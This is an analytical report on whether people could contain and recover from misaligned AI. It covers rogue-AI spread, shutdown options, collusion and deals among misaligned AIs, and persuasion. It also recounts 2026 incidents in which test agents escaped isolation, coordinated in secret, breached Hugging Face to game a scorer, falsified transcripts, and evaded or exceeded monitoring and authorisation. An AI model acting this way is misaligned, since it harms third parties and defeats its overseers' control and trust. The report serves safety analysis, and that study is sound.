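In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) independently checked the project for the security company VulnCheck about five months after it began. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also could not reconcile the 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger with the 421 on its dashboard. The security expert Schneier had earlier responded to the May report in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complaining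 that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge its claims.

Flaws stay unpatched mainly because too few people are available to handle them. OpenAI cites research finding that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the new code. Anthropic reports that some maintainers asked it to slow down its reports of flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but as of May that figure could include only flaws already patched, so the true average was probably longer. Companies fixing their own code moved faster, using another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

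OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), on the company's programme for defenders, reports far larger totals. It says that by June people had marked more than 70,000 findings from OpenAI's security tool as fixed, and software had judged over 500,000 to be fixed. These are the company's own counts and aren't broken down by severity, so they don't show how much harder an attacker's work became.

Patch the Planet is a much smaller part of Daybreak, and the easiest for outsiders to check. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits review the AI's findings and write patches for open-source projects. A public list from Trail of Bits (2026) shows that projects accepted 37 proposed changes in the first week, with another 27 awaiting a decision. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) shows that some of the accepted changes added tests or security tools rather than fixing flaws. This approach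 helps overworked maintainers more than a pile of reports would, but it requires skilled engineers for every project.

Browsers come closest to the future that Buterin describes. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in V8, and developers fixed three of them within days of introducing them. In May 2026, two days before a hacking competition, Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had reported. Five of the six teams that had entered to attack Firefox then withdrew, and nobody broke into it at the event. But large companies with expert staff maintain these browsers and can update them automatically for users. OpenAI also found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

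None of these figures measures how many users installed the patches. Anthropic warns that its count includes patches that may not be in wide use, so the 629 repaired flaws could still be present on many computers.

### Stopping a system from spreading

A rogue AI system looking for somewhere to run could use any sufficiently powerful computer it can break into. If a million servers are powerful enough and their owners secure 99% of them, the remaining 10,000 may be enough. Buterin expects people to tolerate flaws in unimportant software, but an unimportant server can still host a copy of the system. The system could also rent computers with stolen money instead of breaking into them.

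Imperfect defences can still stop an AI system from spreading between machines, much as air filters can end an epidemic while some people still catch the disease. Suppose each copy of the system breaks into two new machines a day and lasts two days before defenders remove it. Each copy makes four more, so the number grows quickly. If better security cut the rate to one machine every two days and better monitoring removed copies after one day, each copy would make half a copy on average, and the outbreak would shrink. But one undetected copy could restart the outbreak after it seemed to be over.

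Monitoring matters as much as patching in this example, and Irregular's results are somewhat encouraging. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws but hardly better at evasion, succeeding in 52% of tests compared with 51% for Sol. Defenders may therefore still notice an attacker they cannot keep out. The size of leading models also helps defenders, because these models need specialised chips that most homes and offices lack.

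None of this stops a system from misusing access that people have given it, as the AI does in the race ending of *AI 2027*. If half of successful takeovers would use such access and the other half would depend on breaking into computers, even perfectly secure software would lower q only from 1 to 0.5.

The 2026 tests suggest that society could survive an escape by a system with roughly the abilities of Mythos Preview, if defenders noticed the escape early and the system still depended on people for power and chips. This is a judgement, because no published test let such a system try to spread against a determined defence. The evidence for survival is much weaker at the level of Astra, which defeated hardened software in OpenAI's own tests. For superhuman systems, the only support is Buterin's argument that defenders would improve too.

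### Keeping power, water and communications running

Keeping a town supplied with water is in some ways easier than stopping an AI from spreading, because defenders know which systems matter and can concentrate on them. Engineers can replace a pump's network connection with a manual control, or install a simple mechanical valve that prevents dangerous pressure in the pipes even if an intruder takes over the pump's computer.

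Some operators of essential services already have early access to AI for defence. Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of an Anthropic announcement, reports the programme's expansion to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, with an emphasis on power, water, healthcare and communications. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for the defenders who need it most. These programmes help find flaws, but a small water company may still lack the staff to repair them, and there may be no patch for its old controllers.

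Operators also need to plan for attacks that succeed. Grid engineers can rehearse restarting power stations without outside electricity, and hospitals can keep fuel for their generators. Ukrainian engineers restored power within hours after a cyberattack in 2015, partly by operating switches by hand. Staff can do this only if manual switches still exist and somebody knows how to use them, and automation tends to remove both the switches and the skills.

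Services also depend on one another. Suppose a hospital has fuel for four days, and the grid takes three days to restart if its engineers can talk to one another. Their phones may depend on masts whose batteries last only hours. If losing contact adds two days to the restart, the hospital will run out of fuel. Backup radios for the engineers might then save more lives than extra security on the hospital's computers.

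Physical damage is harder to recover from than disrupted software. Engineers can reinstall a program in hours or days if they have a clean copy, but replacing a large power transformer can take a year or more. An AI that destroyed hundreds of these transformers could cause a very long disaster, but people could still recover if they kept control of the factories that make replacements. The disaster would become irrecoverable if the AI kept enough control of computers or industry to stop the repairs.

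AISI's Cooling Tower results show that AI can now complete a simulated attack on an industrial site. They don't show how much damage a real site would suffer, because the simulation had no active defenders and couldn't measure how well a region copes without power. Real exercises in which operators disconnect their computers and run a service by hand would provide more useful evidence.

### Shutting a rogue system down

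A system is easiest to shut down while it runs only on its developer's computers. After strengthening its controls in 2026, OpenAI began monitoring the reasoning and actions of every Astra-based model that uses tools. The monitors alert staff who can stop the work. But Astra can sometimes avoid the monitors when testers instruct it to carry out sabotage, and it is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. OpenAI regards monitoring as a second layer of defence that cannot replace alignment.

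If the system escaped to a few data centres, their owners could cut the power or disconnect the network. They would lose business, but people elsewhere could carry on as normal. Shutting the system down would be harder with each additional country or company that had to act, especially if it could move its copies before everyone agreed.

Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of human extinction, wrote a separate RAND paper in 2025 that examined three options for countering a rogue AI that had spread around the world. Governments could shut down the internet worldwide, release specialised AI to fight the rogue system, or detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He concluded that existing tools might not work and that all three options could do enormous harm.

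Shutting down the internet would interrupt payments, food deliveries and medical services. Thousands of separate organisations run its networks, so governments would struggle to shut them all down at once. Even if they succeeded, copies of the AI would keep running wherever they had power. The copies couldn't coordinate over the internet, which might give people time to search data centres one by one.

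Specialised AI could hunt for the rogue system's copies or occupy the computers they need. This would do less immediate damage than cutting off everyone's internet, but the defensive AI would have to spread across computers much as its target had. If it also turned out to be misaligned, people would have two rogue systems to remove. Developers would need to build and test it beforehand, when they might know little about the system it would have to fight.

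A nuclear electromagnetic pulse would be the most destructive option. Covering the world would take many detonations, and other nuclear powers might mistake the launches for an attack. Shielded data centres might survive while ordinary power grids failed, so the loss of power, water and hospital care could kill a great many people without removing the AI.

These options would be so disruptive that leaders would be slow to use them. If leaders thought there was only a 10% chance that an AI was trying to take over, they would probably wait for better evidence before shutting down the internet, and a capable system could use the delay to spread or to persuade them that nothing was wrong. Preparing essential services to work offline would make acting early less disruptive. If a country's hospitals, water companies and food suppliers could manage for two weeks without the internet, its leaders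 could disconnect on a suspicion rather than risk waiting until disconnecting no longer helped.

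## Whether rivals and institutions could hold a misaligned leading system in check

People trying to stop a rogue AI would do much better with help from another AI that was nearly as capable. In arguing for defence, Buterin assumes they would have this help. When Kokotajlo posted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong in July 2025, he debated this assumption in the comments with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who also write about AI takeover. They disagreed about whether such an AI would exist, whose side it would take and how much it could achieve. They offered arguments rather than evidence, but later studies are relevant to some of those arguments.

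### How long a lead is too long

Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind the leading AI would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, even while AI was rapidly speeding up its own development. Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems fine, because taking over the world and rolling out new physical infrastructure would both take years.

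Part of this disagreement is about how fast industry would grow. Suppose the leading AI and its rival both build robot factories, and the rival starts six months later. The rival's output stays at about 70% of the leader's if output doubles every year, but at only an eighth if it doubles every two months.

Davidson's reply is weaker for hacking and persuasion, which don't require factories. If AI research ran at ten times its normal pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of normal progress. With that lead, the leading AI could break into its rival's computers before either had built much.

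A misaligned leading system could also use its advantage to get rid of rivals. Kokotajlo imagines the leading companies and their AIs spending 2028 absorbing competitors, partnering with them or driving them out of business with better products. By the time anyone needed Buterin's second AI, the company that made it might no longer be independent. Competition authorities could block some of these mergers. Davidson also concludes that governments shouldn't merge all advanced AI work into one project. With several projects, people have an ally if even one of them solves alignment.

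### How close the leading developers are

AI models have held the lead only briefly since 2024. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the top score for about a year, but the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, and no model after GPT-4 led for much longer than three months.

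Epoch AI's scores for the spring of 2026 show how close the field was.

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 |

The four American developers' scores were about four points apart, less than the uncertainty in the scores. Meta's model roughly matched the models OpenAI and Anthropic had released two months earlier. The race was still close in November 2026, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

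Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or eight points, behind the best closed ones. The gap may since have widened for Chinese developers, who make many open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that they could fall up to nine months behind because they are losing access to advanced chips and the outputs of Western models.

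The figures for American companies are within the range that Kokotajlo hopes for, but those for open-weight models are outside it. These figures cover only released models, and a company could be further ahead with a model it keeps for its own research, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. We also can't infer from them whether leads would stay this short once AI did most of the research.

A delay of several months may be tolerable for cyber defence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind.

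Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the article calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Even so, the defenders in this incident used a model from outside the leading companies against a leading company's AI, though it is unclear how much the model helped.

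Open-weight models help attackers too. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

### Whether a rival would take humanity's side

A rival close behind the leader would be of little use if it were also misaligned. Kokotajlo expects the extra work of aligning an AI to set a company back by more than three months. If a company two months behind the leader spent another four on alignment, it would fall six months behind, which he thinks is too far. If it skipped the work, it would keep up, but its AI might be misaligned too. Davidson's answer about physical infrastructure matters here because a careful company would have time to do the work if a rival a year behind could still hold the leader in check.

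Having more developers would not necessarily help keep a misaligned leading system in check. The commenter abramdemski pointed out that even thousands of AI companies would be training their systems with similar methods and data. Some may also copy one another through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese companies made much of their progress this way, though several of them deny it. A model trained on the leading system's outputs might also pick up its flaws, so the rivals that had caught up fastest might be the least independent of it.

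Finnveden raised a worse possibility in the discussion of Kokotajlo's post. Even AIs with entirely different histories could all turn out misaligned, and they might then overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. This is the coordinated advantage that Carlsmith describes. Davidson asked why they would conspire with one another rather than with people. If even one sided with people, it could expose all the others. If five AIs were plotting and each had an independent 10% chance of informing on the rest, the chance that at least one would do so is 41%.

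Developers could try to raise that chance through training. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* suggests training some AIs only to find and fix security flaws, with each having to find flaws that the others missed. An AI that kept a flaw secret for later use would do badly in training, and it couldn't be sure that the others would keep quiet. The essay acknowledges that the AIs might still coordinate against people, and suggests making them different enough to make this difficult.

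### Deals between people and misaligned AIs

Finnveden favours offering deals to misaligned AIs, but he doubts that deals would reliably prevent a takeover by AIs that were far smarter than people, used everywhere and strongly motivated to gain resources. He thinks such AIs would probably find a way to communicate with one another. He also thinks people would be unlikely to credibly offer them a large share of all future resources, and that having to do so would itself be a serious loss.

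Davidson replied that people have an advantage in making promises because they have legal institutions they are committed to upholding. AIs planning a takeover couldn't use the courts to hold one another to an agreement, and each would know that the others were willing to lie and break the law. He compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after undermining the rule of law.

Davidson added that people could offer much less to an AI that values each extra unit of resources less than the last. Suppose three misaligned AIs have a 90% chance of taking over and would share the world equally. People offer one of them 5% of the world to change sides, and it is 99% sure they would keep the promise.

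If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the plot is worth 30% of the world to it and the offer about 5%, so it joins the plot. If instead 5% of the world is 90% as good to the AI as having everything, and a third is 97% as good, then the plot is worth about 87% as much as having everything and the offer about 89%, so it sides with people. Another commenter, GideonF, imagined people offering 80% of the world. That would win over even the first AI if it thought people were at least 38% likely to keep their promise, but people would be giving away most of the future.

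Finnveden replied that AIs wouldn't have to trust each other's promises, because they could arrange the takeover so that each kept enough power afterwards to protect its share. He also thought it less than 50% likely that people would make a sufficient offer, even if it would save them. Davidson conceded that very capable AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, whereas people might not, but pointed out that only a few people would need to agree to pay. Finnveden answered that a few individuals couldn't give an AI legal rights that would be hard to reverse, so a lasting guarantee would probably need a government's backing. An AI with modest wants, however, might settle for a large amount of bitcoin.

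A commenter, Thane Ruthenis, rejected the whole idea because people could neither enforce a deal with a superintelligence nor check that it meant to comply. Ruthenis argued that it would betray people once they were no longer useful, and that any tools it gave them for checking would be rigged. This is a strong objection to a deal in which people give an AI power and then rely on its good behaviour. The objection is weaker if the AI only has to inform on other AIs, because it can hand over the evidence before it is rewarded, which requires more trust from the AI than from people.

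People would still have to judge the evidence. Cold Takes compares them to an eight-year-old who hears one adult accuse another of deceit and must decide which is telling the truth. Finnveden thinks that once AIs pass some level of capability, people probably couldn't tell which ones were misaligned. Davidson suggests that some evidence would be easy to understand, such as a record of an AI trying to copy itself out of a company's computers. He accepts that a careful AI might choose a plan too complicated for anyone to explain, but says that having to avoid leaving such evidence would at least rule out simpler plans.

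Davidson's case is most convincing for AIs that are not far above human level. They would still need banks, courts and power companies, and people could follow much of the evidence against them. For a superintelligence, the case depends on people being able to judge claims they may not understand.

### Defences that the leading AI might neglect

A misaligned AI might not have to defeat people's defences if people had asked it to design them. It could leave out the ones that would stop it, or design them badly. Davidson doubted that it could do so undetected. If people noticed that it had missed an idea it should have had, they could train it to stop holding back, and that training might also remove its misalignment.

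Kokotajlo thinks that hiding such neglect would be easy, and compares the AI to OpenAI. If the company's leaders cared strongly about preventing concentrations of power, he argues, they would spend resources on finding better ways to govern AI companies and lobby to make them compulsory. They don't, but few people treat this as proof of bad intentions, because there is no strong consensus that they should do these things. Similarly, the leading AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while leaving out the ones that would work.

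Davidson proposed that employees ask the AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts came up with an excellent idea that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the company could train against that behaviour. He thought a company was unlikely to make this much effort, and he wasn't sure how much it would help.

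A few omissions from the AI's list would prove little, because two honest experts would also produce different lists. The experts can notice that a defence is missing only if they can think of it themselves. An AI that expected the check could also list all 50 defences and then do bad work on the two that mattered most. Employees could improve the check by asking rival companies' AIs for lists too, though AIs with similar training might leave out the same defences.

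Kokotajlo expected the check to fail for a political reason, which he explained by analogy with OpenAI. If outside experts listed the ten best things OpenAI could do about concentrated power, it might well be doing none of them, yet complaints would not force it to change. Finnveden answered that OpenAI could ignore a few non-profits, but not the American government and most of civil society acting together. He thought a company's power over its own AI was more like the power of that larger group. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he had been imagining that the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were suspicious.

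The check is therefore most likely to help where people are already worried. Neglect also matters less for defences that people already understand. Engineers know how to make air filters and backup generators, so they could notice if an AI's designs performed badly in tests. They would have nothing to compare a new kind of vaccine with if only the leading AI knew how to make it.

### Surviving a strike and winning a war

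Kokotajlo thinks that even if all three of Buterin's preconditions held, they would only prevent the leading AI from winning total victory with a sudden strike. Countries such as France could still lose the war that followed.

The difference between stopping a first strike and winning the longer conflict greatly affects q, the chance that an alignment failure is irrecoverable. Suppose defences have an 80% chance of stopping the first strike, but the survivors then have only a 25% chance of winning the longer conflict. People would keep control of their future 20% of the time, so q would be 0.8. Although the defences would stop most first strikes, the strongest AI's permitted chance of alignment failure would be only a quarter higher than if every failure were irrecoverable.

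Finnveden observed that one of these preconditions, local control of physical security, might also hold inside the United States. If different AIs ran different police forces, the leading AI would not control every armed force in the country. He doubted that the police could resist the national military, but thought that different AIs might run different military units too, because governments may want several companies to supply the military with AI. This would not protect people if all of those AIs were misaligned and worked together.

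Kokotajlo thinks the United States could build up its forces in this way but wouldn't. Using several suppliers would be costly and slow it down in a race with China. In *AI 2027*, US leaders also decide early on that their AI is aligned, and everything they see afterwards seems to confirm it. Finally, an AI that was superhuman at politics could lobby against the plan. Governments could deal with the first obstacle now, since it is an ordinary problem of military spending, but the longer they wait, the harder the other two get to overcome.

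Kokotajlo expects the attacker to have the advantage, so he puts more weight on keeping the most powerful AIs aligned. He notes that society deals with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour would not be feasible. He thinks people might be able to live with misalignment in weaker AIs, but not in the strongest. He agrees with Buterin that a single AI hegemon would be dangerous, and wants countries to regulate the most advanced AI together. Another commenter objected that the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution at the UN Security Council, so agreements between individual countries may be more realistic.

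### Whether people would choose to defend themselves

All these defences depend on people wanting them. A misaligned AI might persuade voters that air filters are a waste of money, or a general that it can safely run the whole army. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI would be much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests.

The best evidence on this comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026). It reports four experiments in which persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 people across 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers compared their change in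 agreement with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

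The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second experiment, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Their results did not improve by a statistically significant amount. In the first two experiments, none of the study's 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

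The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People were also very poor at noticing false claims.

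In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. This is weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, because giving away a few pence is a very small sacrifice.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

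One conversation with a stranger is therefore unlikely to make someone permanently give up on defending themselves. But an official may have to decide within days of talking to an AI, and many officials would talk to it every day. The study did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Its participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to a long chat, and an AI would find it harder to get the attention of people who had not.

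The results suggest some fairly easy precautions. An agency could limit how much text an AI may submit in favour of a proposal, or make officials wait before approving irreversible steps such as giving an AI control of weapons. Nobody has tested whether these rules would protect officials from a more capable AI, and a waiting period would be harmful in an emergency.

Buterin proposes giving each person their own defensive AI. The failure of coaching strengthens his case because it suggests that training people would not be enough. An AI could read as fast as the persuader wrote, and Hackenburg and colleagues already used AI to check the claims in their study's conversations. But they used the results only for analysis and did not show them to participants, so we don't know whether seeing them would have made people harder to persuade. The defensive AI would also have to point out what the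 persuader had left out, because fact-checking offers little protection against a misleading selection of true claims.

Buterin wants these AIs to run on people's own devices, which limits how capable they can be. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip were up to a year behind the best models. Such models may be good enough to catch an ordinary scam, but the gap is much bigger than the three months Kokotajlo hopes for between leading companies.

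Kokotajlo's more basic objection is that in the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but by then the leading American AI could hold them back with regulations and distractions. The only other AI capable enough to check its advice is Chinese and also misaligned, and American leaders would be right not to trust it.

The leading AI might not need to argue especially well if leaders already trusted it, as they do in the race ending. A defensive AI that found no false statements in the leading AI's advice would have little to warn leaders about.

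## Whether developers and governments correct course after failures they survive

Leaders who trust an AI system too much might change their minds if a smaller failure exposed their mistake while they could still act. For a failure to lead to a lasting improvement, somebody has to notice it, find its cause and repair it, and the repair has to work on the stronger systems that follow. If each of these four steps independently succeeded 80% of the time, about 41% of failures would lead to a lasting improvement. Developers who needed five improvements would have to survive about twelve failures.

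In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into real systems during testing. The companies' responses are the best evidence so far on whether developers complete these steps.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models.

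The isolation failed, and agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They attacked the company to get a passing score, though nobody had told them to attack it.

OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

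This was a large-scale, partial alignment failure. The agents knowingly went beyond their task and harmed another company, but people could still stop them.

### How OpenAI noticed

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | Warning or failure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents continued to use the board in June |
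| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | They rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not trace the activity until after an alert on 19 July |
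| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | It stopped the tests, told Hugging Face and disclosed the incident the next day |

The repair in early July closed the routes that staff knew about, but agents found another within two days. The managers handling the repair did not realise that the message board was important, although colleagues had seen agents using one in May. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner on the basis of some of the early signals.

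Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI discovered its own role because agents went on to attack its internal systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to make the connection.

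### What limited the harm

Ordinary resilience deserves part of the credit. Hugging Face's staff contained the intrusion and had already replaced two of the stolen credentials when OpenAI contacted them. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, but Modal says the barriers protecting the rest of its platform held.

The agents' narrow aims also helped. They were trying to pass a test, and METR found no sign of a larger plan behind the attack. Many stopped early on 12 July because their runs ended, for reasons METR could not establish. Agents trying to keep operating could have done much more with the same access. By 19 July, agents inside OpenAI had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool.

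The incident therefore shows that people could survive a failure by these agents, which were not trying to stay in control. It is weaker evidence that people could survive a failure by similarly capable agents that were trying to stay in control.

### Finding the cause

OpenAI traced much of the behaviour to its own tests and training. ExploitGym included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked without success, the more likely they were to look for a way around the rules.

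Training had made this worse. When the proper tools were missing or broken, agents sometimes finished a task by exploiting the computers around them, and OpenAI's automated scoring rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more often. OpenAI had also trained that model to be persistent and to work with other agents, both of which customers value.

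This explanation is plausible, and developers can test it by changing the rewards and seeing whether the behaviour declines. But OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions online. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours, but held back from submitting them because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. In METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hiding the answers better would help if OpenAI is right, but would do little if METR is.

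Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she too had expected to find agents stealing answers. She lists this among five things she got badly wrong. Outsiders who had read only OpenAI's first announcement could easily have drawn the wrong lesson.

The investigators had limited access. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained passages that agents had falsified. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it admits that some of its editorial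 choices reflected a concern not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR also wants investigators to have more access, so that they can run the models, interview staff and search the training data. Investigators could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the misbehaviour disappears, which would test OpenAI's explanation directly.

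### The first pause and the September incident

OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. It had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It was also concerned about the hacking ability of its next model, Astra. During the pause, its engineers strengthened the isolation of test environments and extended monitoring to many previously unmonitored runs.

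The new monitoring was meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also calculated that this system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but it is easier to design a monitor that catches an attack when engineers already know what the attack looked like.

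OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. On 20 September, an agent in training that OpenAI had meant to work offline got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

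Detection had improved greatly since July, when OpenAI took eleven days to receive the alert that exposed its agents' escape. Stopping the run still took much longer than the half-hour OpenAI had set for its most serious alerts, though staff may not have treated this as one. The isolation had also failed again, despite weeks of work to strengthen it. Reaching a chatbot is a minor breach, but a more dangerous system could do a lot of harm in two and a half hours.

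OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This was not the model involved on 20 September. In internal tests, it sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and misreported what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a product launch because of it, which is how iterative correction is supposed to work.

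### Incidents at other companies

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had hacked real systems during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. The timing suggests that OpenAI's scandal may have led the other companies to check their own records, and that some of these failures would otherwise have become public later or not at all.

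Anthropic was slower to change its plans. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were good enough to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of August it had changed course, explaining in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

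Rai also mentions that an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system database, and that OpenAI said it might uncover more incidents as it reviewed its models' past actions. A developer that finds such an intrusion months later may still learn from it, but the delay does much more harm to the database's owner, who can't replace stolen passwords or warn patients until someone tells them about the intrusion. A society recovers from failures faster if developers must notify victims promptly, even before they understand what happened.

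### Learning or luck?

An optimist can point to OpenAI, which disclosed its role in an escape a day after discovering that role, let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts, and published evidence that its own training had rewarded the misbehaviour. It then gave up weeks of work and a product launch. The next known escape was much smaller, and OpenAI caught it within minutes.

A pessimist would reply that agents escaped in May, twice in the summer and again in September, and that the last two escapes each followed a repair. Hugging Face discovered the worst of these failures, and its effects were limited partly by the goals the agents happened to have. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume, as any company could. Anthropic had promised to stop training if its models became too capable to control, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*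 (2026) notes that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026.

Incident counts alone can't show whether a company has corrected course, because they can rise even as its systems become safer. Suppose a company has 100 escapes a year and notices 10 of them. If it then halves the number of escapes and notices 90% of those that remain, its reported total rises from 10 to 45. To tell improvement from deterioration, outsiders would also need to know how many runs the company monitors and how often its monitors miss escapes that testers stage.

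It would also help to know who finds each failure first and what caused it. If developers are learning, they should increasingly find failures before the victims do, and before there are any victims. If the agent on 20 September learned to break out because of the same kind of reward as the agents in July, OpenAI had not fixed the alignment problem. If the cause was different, the earlier fix may have worked, but developers may have many more such problems to find.

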